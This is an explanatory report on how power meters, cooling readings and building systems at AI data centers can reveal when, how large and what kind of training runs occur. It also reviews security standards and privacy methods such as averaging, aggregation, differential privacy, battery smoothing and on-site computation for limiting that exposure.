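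The standard requires a lab to develop, train and internally use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Every system with a network path to those models must be in a Red Zone, an area built like a secure US intelligence facility, with shielding against radio leakage and no wireless devices. Vendors may enter only with a continuous escort who holds the lab's highest clearance, and the lab logs everything the vendors do.

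These rules would close several routes to facility data. For example, a server on that network couldn't stream readings to NVIDIA's cloud, and a visiting technician couldn't walk from the pumps to the power panels. But none of the controls covers building management systems (BMSs), meters, or the readings a site sends to vendors and utilities. The assets to be protected include models, research, inputs and outputs, but not power logs.

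Thiergart and colleagues require power conditioning to stop anyone from analyzing the signals that computers leave on their supply lines. The requirement comes from TEMPEST, the US government's rules on unintended emissions, which are mainly about fast signals that could carry traces of the data. A filter on a supply line has to let the grid's 60-hertz current through, and slower changes in demand pass with it. Conditioning equipment that stores energy could also flatten the one-second training cycle, but it couldn't hide a 48-megawatt rise that lasts 70 days, because the power still has to come through the utility's meter.

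The standard's last defense against model theft, a physical cap on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, wouldn't protect the power data either. The cap works only if the model is far larger than anything that needs to leave. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, while the 6,720 site-meter readings in the worked example would fit in about 54 kilobytes. At a rate low enough to make copying the model take a century, the whole power log could leave in three minutes.

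It is also unclear whether the building management system (BMS) belongs inside or outside the air gap. Mission Control and the BMS exchange messages when a rack leaks, so a lab that wants this feature would have to put the BMS inside the isolated network, where no equipment maker could monitor it remotely. If the lab left the BMS outside, it would lose the link, and the standard would let the BMS send its readings to anyone. Thiergart and colleagues list a related open question, how to isolate power and cooling that several Red Zones share.

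Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, and existing high-security baselines are supposed to supply most of the rest. Facility data arguably still belongs on the early list, because an operator decides before the building opens where the meters go, who owns them and what the grid company may record.

### What NIST covers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US agency whose security guidelines many organizations follow. Its July draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), covers only the computing environment. It leaves the building, its staff, and the operational technology (OT) that runs power and cooling to a separate effort. Where it mentions attacks on power and cooling, the danger it describes is that someone shuts the site down.

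Guo and Tomlinson do describe one source of power readings, a small management processor in each server that collects temperature, power draw and fan speed. Administrators reach it over a separate network, and Guo and Tomlinson worry that an attacker could use it to take over the server. Someone locked out of a rack's PDU could also use these processors to measure the rack's power by adding up the servers' readings. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review of widely used standards by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, recommends isolating these management networks and giving them top priority. The reason it gives is that a break-in there could spread across the cluster, but isolation would also protect the power readings.

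The NIST draft is voluntary for private companies, but the law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST publications ended up in procurement rules and contracts, and that this one may too. If the companion work on power and cooling arrives later, or covers only sabotage, many contracts could have the same gap. NIST has at least put OT and power on the agenda of a workshop on AI data center security.

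NIST's general *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) covers building automation and equipment that measures physical conditions. LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), a set of lecture notes, summarizes the guide's network advice as keeping office computers, control systems and safety systems in separate zones, with a buffer zone for shared services. NIST's 2026 draft revision of the guide, open for comment until November 30, adds material on building automation and on connecting OT to the cloud. Both versions aim to secure equipment without compromising its performance, reliability or safety. That is the right priority for a pump, but it gives less help with protecting readings that can't harm the pump but reveal what the customer is doing.

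NIST handles leakage through physical signals separately. In its main catalog of security controls, which Thiergart and colleagues build on, NIST tells organizations to follow national policy on emissions according to how sensitive their information is. Emissions are signals that escape from equipment by accident. Operators record meter readings on purpose and often have to share them under a contract, so shielding the equipment does not protect those readings.

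### Guidance that names these readings

The most direct warning is in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries wrote together. The guidance is about adding AI to the control systems of power plants, waterworks and similar infrastructure, but it includes voltage, temperature, pressure and flow among the data that operators should protect first, because such readings can give insight into an organization's activities.

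The agencies call these readings ephemeral, but add that they may last longer if someone uses them to train an AI model, because the model can retain them in statistical form. If a predictive maintenance vendor trains a model on its customers' data, traces of a lab's load pattern could remain in that model even after the lab has the vendor delete every stored reading.

Network diagrams and equipment inventories, by contrast, keep their value for years, and the agencies want operators to protect those as well. This is easy to overlook for AI workloads, because a list matching meters to racks contains no readings. But someone who has the readings can use the list to work out which rack in the cluster each one came from.

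### A contractor who needs pump temperatures

Suppose a lab hires a contractor to maintain the pumps in a liquid-cooled hall. The contractor needs pump temperature readings, because a failing bearing runs hot, but doesn't need rack power readings.

The lab would start by putting the pump controllers and the power meters on separate networks. If they shared one, a technician who plugged in a laptop to check a pump could also query every meter, since Modbus and BACnet don't require a password. With separate networks, the laptop could reach only the cooling equipment.

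If the contractor wants readings at its own office, the lab can send them through a one-way gateway, such as a data diode, to keep intruders there from reaching the pumps. The gateway doesn't filter what goes out, so it would also carry rack power readings. Militaries often install diodes in the opposite direction, so that data can enter a secret network but not leave it. A lab wants to block incoming commands and also stop power readings from leaving, and a diode can do only one of these.

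The readings to be shared therefore have to be chosen before they reach the gateway. CISA and its partners recommend that operators push selected data to a staging area that they audit, instead of letting outsiders query the OT network. The lab could use that staging area to check that only pump temperatures leave.

Named accounts with limited roles control what each person who logs in can read. If the whole contracting firm shares one password, a technician who quits can keep using it, and nobody can tell who read what. With named accounts, the lab can close a technician's account when the job ends and can limit its role to the pumps. Many meters and controllers have no accounts, so the lab has to block direct access to them and make technicians go through a server that has accounts. NVIDIA's message broker, which has access lists, could be that server.

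In April 2026, CISA and four partner agencies went further, calling on owners of operational technology (OT) to judge every request by identity, context and risk rather than by the network it comes from, according to CSO Online's *Dismantle implicit trust in OT networks, CISA tells critical infrastructure operators* (2026). A technician who plugged into the cooling network would then be unable to read its data without a valid account.

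Some repairs require a remote session. A permanent connection would let the contractor, or a thief with the contractor's password, view the system at any time. The usual alternative is a jump host, an intermediate computer that the technician connects through for one job while the lab watches and records the session. Water utilities have the same problem with their vendors, and NIST (2026) built and demonstrated secure remote access for them in a laboratory.

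Logging reads helps operators notice when a technician with a legitimate account looks at more data than the job requires. Operators have an obvious reason to log changes, because a wrong setting can stop a pump. Reading data doesn't disrupt equipment, so operators have to make a deliberate decision to log it. The multinational guidance gives a hypothetical example of AI-assisted generator maintenance in which the operator logs any access to the combined data, as well as any change. Looking up one pump before a visit is routine work, but a technician who downloads the history of every pump each Monday should have to explain why.

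Keeping readings for only a short time limits what a thief can learn with a stolen password. If the server keeps ten days of readings, a thief who gets in during the fifth week of a 70-day run sees a flat line that shows neither the start nor the end of the run. But bearings wear out over months, so the contractor has good reason to want a longer history of pump temperatures. The lab can keep that history and still delete the power readings early.

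A contract has to cover what the contractor does with the readings. It could allow their use only for maintaining these pumps, forbid pooling them with other customers' data or training models on them, and require deletion when the work ends. A lab that doesn't negotiate may be accepting terms like Schneider Electric's from 2019, which included a perpetual license to reuse customers' data. NIST's catalog has a control for passing a contractor's security obligations on to its subcontractors. CISA and its partners suggest asking vendors whether their product can run on the customer's premises without the vendor's cloud. If it can, the lab needs far fewer of these clauses.

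### What the pumps give away

Even a contractor who follows the rules and sees only pump readings might learn something about the racks. Many cooling systems run their pumps faster as the servers produce more heat. A pump's power use rises with roughly the cube of the flow, so 20% more flow takes about 73% more power, and the motor gets hotter. If every pump in a hall warmed up on the same afternoon and stayed warm for ten weeks, the contractor could guess that a large job had started. Readings from constant-speed pumps would reveal much less.

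| Reading | Does the contractor need it? | What it can show about the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Pump motor and bearing temperature | Yes | Roughly when the load changed, if pump speed follows heat |
| Pump speed | Usually | The same, more clearly |
| Coolant supply temperature | Sometimes | Little, if the controls hold it steady |
| Coolant flow, with supply and return temperatures | For some faults | Most of the racks' power, by calculation |
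| Rack power | No | The racks' power, directly |

The fourth row is easy to get wrong because a harmless-sounding role named "cooling, read only" would probably include flow and both temperatures, which together are nearly as good as a power meter. Whoever sets up the account has to know the physics, or at least ask someone who does.

New cooling software may change which readings are sensitive. Uptime Intelligence published a chart from the Phaidra pilot in which the coolant supply temperature spikes while the accelerators' power swings. Most of the spikes disappear once the software takes over, so the supply temperature should reveal less than before. But the software prevents the spikes by constantly adjusting its target temperature in response to the racks' power, so anyone who could read those targets might get a fair picture of the load.

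### Isolation or live data

All of this assumes that some readings leave the controls network, which many security specialists would prefer to prevent. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that an industry coalition asked CISA in October 2026 for binding rules on federal agencies' operational technology (OT). The coalition pointed to attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Much of the equipment involved should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and wasn't separated from other networks. NIST also warns that connecting building systems to corporate networks and the cloud significantly raises the risk of attack.

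Uptime Intelligence, by contrast, argues that restricting the exchange of data between OT and IT is "no longer justifiable for many operators", because denser racks and AI equipment force them to find spare power and cooling as conditions change. A weekly file is too infrequent for this. One global colocation company is exploring data diodes and DCIM software to see the free capacity at all its sites in real time, so that it can move AI jobs to sites with room. Uptime Intelligence acknowledges that live exchange needs ports and channels that stay open, and that read-only access doesn't prevent every compromise.

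Both camps are concerned mainly with sabotage and downtime. An air gap protects the privacy of a training run less than it appears to if staff still carry data across it. A month of readings on a USB drive reveals the start and size of a run as well as a live feed does. The delay gives some protection, since a rival or an investor would prefer to know today.

Data exchanged live doesn't have to leave the site, either. Meta's software throttles accelerators using readings from its own racks, and Mission Control can respond to leaks inside the customer's data center. A lab that owns its building could connect the racks to the cooling system and update both every second without sending any data outside.

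Uptime Intelligence has a strong case about the separation between an operator's own servers and its own pumps, but a weaker one about outside clouds. A lab that wants cooling control like Phaidra's could reasonably ask to run the software on its own machines. The colocation company's plan is a harder case because its purpose is to combine sites. Free capacity is what a site can supply minus what its tenants are using, so a live map of free capacity also shows the tenants' load. A data diode would not prevent staff with access to the map from seeing that load.

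### When the reader is entitled to the data

NIST's catalog defines flow control as regulating where information can travel, "without regard to subsequent accesses to that information". Once a reading reaches the contractor's server, the lab's network zones, roles and logs no longer cover it. The contractor's staff can copy it into a spreadsheet or remember it. Anyone who breaks into the contractor's systems or buys the company also gets the past readings stored there.

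A contract can forbid misuse, but to enforce it the lab would have to notice a breach and prove it. Someone who learned of a training run from pump temperatures could claim to have guessed it from satellite images or industry gossip. Penalties and audits should still deter a company from routinely exploiting its customers' data for profit, but they do much less to stop one employee from passing on a single tip.

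Vetting has a similar gap. Thiergart and colleagues propose assigning every position in the lab one of five sensitivity levels, with background checks and monitoring to match. But the people who read the lab's power load at a utility or a landlord's billing office don't work for the lab, so it can't vet them.

Operators also tend to approve access one request at a time. A firm that services both the pumps and the backup power supplies might hold two accounts, each properly limited to its own equipment. The firm would then be able to learn from the power supplies' load what the pump account was set up to hide, and a reviewer would see nothing wrong with either account.

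The pump contractor can be denied the sensitive readings because the job doesn't require them. But a landlord that bills for electricity needs to know its tenants' power use, and a utility needs to know demand to balance it with supply. Access roles and gateways can't withhold power readings from parties that need them, but the lab can still negotiate how detailed those readings are. A monthly total is enough to charge for energy at a flat price, while a 15-minute record also shows the afternoon on which a training run began.

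## Smart-meter methods for recording and sharing less

Household electricity meters used to record a monthly total. Smart meters typically report every 10 to 15 minutes, so electricity companies have had to decide how much detail to collect. Researchers have proposed ways to record and share less data from homes, and these methods can be tried on data centers too. But one home's power use can be hard to pick out among thousands of similar homes, while a 40-megawatt training run usually has no similar load nearby to mask it.

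### What household readings revealed

Each kind of appliance draws power in its own pattern, called a load signature. Researchers can compare a home's readings with a library of signatures to predict which appliances it contains and when people use them. Those times reveal routines. For example, a burst of power from a coffee maker or hair dryer shows when someone got up (Westrich, 2025, *Privacy-Preserving Analytics for Smart Meter (AMI) Data*).

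In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit held that a city's collection of smart-meter readings was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. Naperville, Illinois, ran the local electric utility, read its customers' meters every 15 minutes and stored the results for up to three years. Residents couldn't opt out, and a group of them sued. In an earlier case, police had pointed a thermal camera at a house to detect heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The judges thought that meter readings taken over time could identify such lamps with more confidence.

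The judges nevertheless found the search reasonable because utility staff collected the data, the police needed a warrant or court order to get it, and the meters helped the city restore power after outages and vary prices by time of day. They warned that shorter intervals or easier access for the police could change the result.

The ruling would probably do little to protect a data center. It restricts governments, but many of the organizations that hold a lab's readings are private companies. Its reasoning also depends on the special protection of the home. California's rules for household data are closer to what a lab would want in a contract. According to Westrich, utilities there may use the readings freely for billing and running the grid. For other purposes, such as marketing, they must get the customer's consent or make the customer unidentifiable.

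### Averaging over a longer window

Suppose the power of the accelerators in the worked example swings by 12 megawatts, 0.9 times a second. A meter that averages over a window of τ seconds records only a fraction of a cycle that repeats f times a second:

fraction = |sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

The sine never exceeds 1, so the fraction never exceeds 1/(πfτ). For a 60-second window and 0.9 cycles per second, that limit is 0.59%, or about 70 kilowatts of the 12 megawatts. The actual fraction at 0.9 cycles per second is zero, because the window holds exactly 54 cycles.

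These methods preserve slower patterns better than faster ones. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) uses a published power record of a training job whose deepest dips came about 22 seconds apart. The table compares the two.

| Averaging window | What remains of a 0.9 Hz cycle | What remains of a 22-second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 11% | Over 99% |
| 1 minute | Under 0.6% | About 9% |
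| 15 minutes | Under 0.04% | Under 1% |

Averaging therefore hides the type of workload, but only if the averaging window is much longer than the slowest regular pattern in the power use. It does almost nothing to hide the workload's scale, because the 48-megawatt rise at the site meter is already an average.

An observer can also estimate a run's start time closely from averaged readings. Suppose one 15-minute reading is 16 megawatts above the old level and the next is 48 above it. The run must have been on for a third of the first window, so it began about ten minutes in. The same arithmetic works on monthly totals. If the run starts ten days into a 30-day month, that month's energy use rises by 23 gigawatt-hours, and the next month's by 34.6. The ratio is two-thirds, so the run was on for 20 of the first 30 days. This assumes the rest of the site's load stayed the same. An unexplained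 gigawatt-hour, perhaps from hot weather, would move the estimated date by almost a day.

Monthly totals are enough for billing at a flat price, but many large customers pay for their highest demand or pay prices that change by the hour, which requires more frequent readings. Utilities also compare a site's planned and actual use every 5 to 15 minutes and may charge a penalty for the difference, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA.

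Cooling and electrical protection need much faster data, since a one-minute average could arrive too late to stop an overloaded panel from tripping. The operator can keep fast readings in the control system for as long as they are useful there, and average only the copies it stores or sends out.

### Adding customers together

California's 15/15 rule, which dates from 1997, allows a utility to release customers' combined energy use if the total covers at least 15 customers and none of them accounts for more than 15% of it. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting Rules to Provide Access to Energy Usage and Usage-Related Data* (2014) applies the same thresholds to the monthly figures that utilities post for commercial, agricultural and industrial customers in each ZIP code. For homes, it requires at least 100 customers. If a ZIP code falls short, the utility must combine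 it with neighboring ones until the total meets the requirements.

The 48-megawatt site would meet the 15% limit only in a total of at least 320 megawatts, so the other customers would have to use at least 272 megawatts. Few ZIP codes have that much other industry. For the largest planned sites, even merging every ZIP code in California might not be enough. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) gives projections of 2 to 10 gigawatts for AI sites, each equal to 6 to 32% of California's load. By those figures, a site larger than about 5 gigawatts would exceed the limit even in a statewide total.

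Dominion Energy's *Aggregate Data Request* describes a simpler method used in Virginia. Anyone may request the combined energy use of at least 15 addresses over up to 36 months, and Dominion leaves out any address that accounts for more than 15% of the total. This keeps a dominant site's use private, but it also excludes the customer that neighbors are probably asking about.

A site that passes the test may not be hidden, either. If the other customers use a steady 272 megawatts, a new 48-megawatt run raises the total by 18%, and anyone who knows the area has only one data center can guess the cause. The rule hides a run better in a cluster of similar sites. Among 15 data centers of 48 megawatts each, one run is less than 7% of the total, and a reader wouldn't know which site it belonged to.

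Some utilities require much less aggregation. Elevate Energy's *Aggregated Data Access* describes an Illinois practice of releasing totals for as few as four customers, as long as no customer accounts for more than 80% of the total. The 48-megawatt site could meet this rule with only 12 megawatts of other load, and the total would be a close estimate of the site's use.

Someone could also combine permitted totals to work out a single customer's usage, by requesting the total for 16 customers and subtracting the total for 15 of them. The California decision cites a warning about such overlapping requests from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. A utility therefore has to check each request against earlier ones.

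When aggregation works, as in the EU's national totals, it hides the timing, scale and type of any one site's workload from the public. But it can't replace the individual readings. A landlord can't bill 15 tenants from one total, and a cooling system has to send water to the hot rack. Grid operators also need to know where the load is, because a fault affects the sites near it.

### Adding random noise

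Differential privacy limits how much a published figure can reveal about any one contributor. The publisher adds random noise, chosen so that the result would be almost as likely without that contributor. To apply this to the training run, compare two situations that are identical except that the 40-megawatt load is on in one and off in the other. For every value that the publisher might release, the definition requires:

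P(value with the run) ≤ e^ε × P(value without the run)

The same must hold with the two situations swapped. A smaller value of the parameter ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, no published value can be more than about 2.7 times as likely in one situation as in the other. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the run had happened could be at most 73% sure of it after seeing the published value.

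The usual way to achieve this is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. Its scale, the change to hide divided by ε, is 40 megawatts here. The probability falls by a factor of e for every 40 megawatts away from zero, so switching the run on or off changes the probability of any result by at most that factor. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 57 megawatts.

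This strongly protects a single reading. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) restates the definition as a limit on detectors. At ε = 1, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can recognize the run at most 2.7% of the time, whatever method it uses. But the reading would be nearly useless. If the site drew exactly 40 megawatts, 18% of the published values would be negative.

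The protection also weakens as the publisher releases more readings. *Differentially Private Publication of Electricity Time Series Data in Smart Grids* (2024) gives the basic rule that the ε values of successive releases add up. With a reading every 15 minutes, averaging a day's 96 readings cuts the noise from 57 megawatts to about 6, which would make a 40-megawatt rise obvious. Keeping the total ε at 1 over the run's 6,720 readings would, under the basic rule, require noise with a standard deviation of 380 gigawatts, about nine times what all American data centers draw. Tighter methods of adding up the privacy loss would still require gigawatts of noise.

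Noise too weak to hide the run can still make bills inaccurate. With 57 megawatts of noise on every 15-minute reading, a month's energy total would typically be off by about 760 megawatt-hours, or $76,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Hafeez, Rehmani and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Implications of Implementing Local Differential Privacy for Smart grids*, also point out that when meters add their own noise, a dishonest customer could under-report energy use and the utility couldn't distinguish this from the noise. Cooling software and grid operators can't use such readings at all, since they would respond to changes that never happened.

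Westrich recommends adding this noise to totals and calls it futile for an individual household's hourly readings. That advice also works well for data centers. Noise of 57 megawatts is 0.14% of a national data-center total of 41.8 gigawatts. Publishing 12 monthly totals with a combined ε of 1 would require noise of about 680 megawatts on each, still under 2%. But the publisher has to set the noise for the largest site it wants to protect. Protecting a two-gigawatt site would raise the noise on a single total to 2.8 gigawatts, or 7%, which would hide ordinary month-to-month growth.

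A published total with this much noise protects timing, scale and type, and the utility can still bill from its exact readings. Anyone buying such a system can use NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to judge the promised protection.

### Batteries between the chips and the meter

A battery changes the power that the meter measures without altering the readings. It charges when the accelerators draw less power and discharges when they draw more, so a meter on the grid side measures a steadier load.

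Jensen and colleagues built a ten-kilowatt prototype at Stanford that sits between a rack and the building's wiring. It passes slow changes in power and weakens fast ones. The cutoff is β/2π cycles per second, where β is the fastest change in power the grid operator allows, as a share of full power per second. The prototype used a β of 10% per second, which puts the cutoff at 0.016 cycles per second. Well above the cutoff, the strength of a power swing falls in proportion to its frequency, so a swing ten times as fast comes through a tenth as strong. At 0.9 cycles per second, about 2% of the swing remains, or 0.2 of the 12 megawatts.

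A sensitive meter might still detect the cycle, because Kimpson and colleagues' tracker compares each fluctuation with others at similar frequencies, which the battery also weakens. Only the meter's own errors or fluctuations from equipment the batteries don't serve, such as pumps, could hide it. Kimpson and colleagues accept that an energy store big enough to flatten the load completely would erase the signature, but they didn't simulate one.

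Smoothing hides slower events less well. About a third of the 22-second pattern would remain. If all the accelerators stopped for 20 seconds to save a checkpoint, the smoothed power would complete 86% of its fall before they resumed. The start and end of the run would stretch to about 30 seconds, which makes no difference to someone with 15-minute readings.

Hiding the start would take far more storage than smoothing out iterations. Evening out one iteration of the whole 40-megawatt load takes less than a kilowatt-hour. To make the site's 48-megawatt rise appear gradually over a day, batteries would have to supply about 576,000 kilowatt-hours, and the utility would still see the new load by the next morning. Storage can therefore hide the type of workload reasonably well, but it does very little to hide the timing or scale.

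Where an operator puts the storage determines who can no longer see the cycle. Choukse and colleagues note that the higher up the power supply the storage is, the more equipment remains exposed to the swings. They were concerned with protecting that equipment, but the meters inside it also remain exposed and can still record the swings.

| Smoothing method | Meters that see a steadier load | Readings that can still follow the cycle |
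|---|---|---|
| Battery at the rack | Landlord's circuit meters, building meters, utility's meter | Chip sensors and fast meters inside the rack |
| Battery at the grid connection | Utility's meter | Chip sensors and fast meters anywhere in the building |
| Dummy work on the accelerators | All power meters, including those on the chips | Counts of data sent between chips |

The backup batteries that many sites already own aren't a good substitute. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) explains that they typically last only minutes and aren't meant for repeated smoothing.

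Smoothing can create new records. A rack battery's current moves opposite to the accelerators' power, so a fast log of that current would contain the cycle that the building's meter no longer shows. Jensen and colleagues' control software checks the battery only every five seconds, which is too slow to capture the cycle, but the sensors used to control the battery are much faster. Microsoft's software for dummy work reads the accelerators' power about 1,000 times a second. An operator who wants to hide the cycle should avoid saving either set of fast readings or sending it to a battery maker's cloud. Energy storage also doesn't change the heat from the accelerators, so coolant readings would still reveal the size of the load.

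Jensen and colleagues spent about $3,500 on parts for the prototype. At the same cost per watt, a 40-megawatt version would cost $14 million. They expect the batteries to last from 10 to 60 years, depending on the workload. Operators can also smooth power use without batteries by setting a minimum power that the accelerators must keep drawing. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, a minimum of 90% of the chip's rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. For a 40-megawatt load running all year, that increase would cost about $3.7 million at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, so the batteries would pay for themselves in about four years.

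Most research on smoothing is meant to protect the grid, and any privacy benefit is a side effect. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) reviews designs that combine supercapacitors, which respond quickly but hold little energy, with batteries, which can supply power for longer. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (November 2026) proposes a controller that uses such a pair to suppress fluctuations near the grid's natural frequencies, and tunes it in simulations. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) describes software smoothing as a useful supplement to other measures.

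Batteries help with both privacy and grid safety. They waste a little energy but don't otherwise affect billing or cooling. They do make outside inspection harder, because an inspector looking for undeclared training would have to put a meter on the accelerators' side of the battery.

### Sending data later, or only after a fault

Delaying publication hides the timing of a training run only until the data comes out. Under California Public Utilities Commission rules, for example, utilities post each quarter's monthly energy totals by the 15th day of the next quarter. A 70-day run that began on January 5 would end in mid-March, but its energy use might not appear until April 15. A rival would learn about the run after it had finished, but perhaps before the lab released the model. A one-year delay would keep the data private until after most models were released.

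Delayed readings are enough for public reports, for the statistics that an equipment maker uses to improve its products, and for billing at the end of the month. Cooling control and grid operation need live readings, so a delay gives no protection against staff at the organizations that run them. It also doesn't hide scale or type permanently. A competitor can still use last year's figures to work out how fast the lab is growing.

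With event-only reporting, equipment sends nothing until something goes wrong. A pump could report a hot bearing without sending its temperature history. In ordinary operation, this would hide the start, size and type of a run from the pump's maker. An alarm set to go off when a hall exceeds 40 megawatts would still reveal the run, while one for a leak or a failed fan would reveal little about the computing. The maker would lose the slow trends that give early warning of wear.

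Grid operators have already had a similar problem, when badly set triggers left them without recordings of disturbances. A site could instead record continuously, keep the recording in its own building for ten days, and share only the part around a disturbance. This would hide the run's start and duration unless they fell within that part. It wouldn't reliably hide the run's type, because even 30 seconds of fast readings contain 27 iterations at 0.9 iterations per second. The grid operator would also have to trust the site not to lose or alter the rest of the recording.

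### Computing the alarm on site

The recipient often needs a result computed from the readings more than the readings themselves. Choukse and colleagues propose a system that continuously checks a data center's power for fluctuations at dangerous frequencies. If it finds any, it slows the accelerators, and if that fails, it cuts power to some circuits. The system needs fast readings to do this, but they can stay inside the data center.

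A utility could use a similar device to enforce a limit like Southern Company's on power fluctuations. The meter would calculate the fluctuation and report only whether it exceeded the limit. A site that stayed within the limit would not reveal the speed or shape of its training cycle. A violation would still strongly suggest AI training, since few other loads of that size fluctuate so quickly. The utility would lose the detailed recording that its engineers need after an unexpected event, unless the meter also stored one on site.

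The same idea works for bills. A meter can multiply each reading by the current price and send only the monthly charge, so the utility can charge hourly prices without collecting hourly data. This hides the type of work and the daily pattern of use. If the price is known, the charge still reveals the month's energy use and therefore roughly the scale of the run, and two consecutive bills may be enough to estimate when it began.

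These designs depend on a meter that both the operator and the utility trust. If the operator controls it, the operator could make it report too low a bill or falsely report that usage is within the limit. If the utility controls it, a software update could make it start sending everything. A sealed meter with public code, and updates that both sides must approve, would reduce both risks. Where several companies only want a combined figure, they could use secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method described by Westrich that gives an exact total without revealing any company's number to the others. It requires more computing and communication than simple addition.

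Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI data centers. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026) proposes a three-phase scheme in which data centers adjust where they run workloads to help the grid, while keeping their operations private. The scheme could let a grid operator ask for help without seeing a list of jobs. The utility's meter would still record the resulting load, including a 48-megawatt rise on the day a run began.
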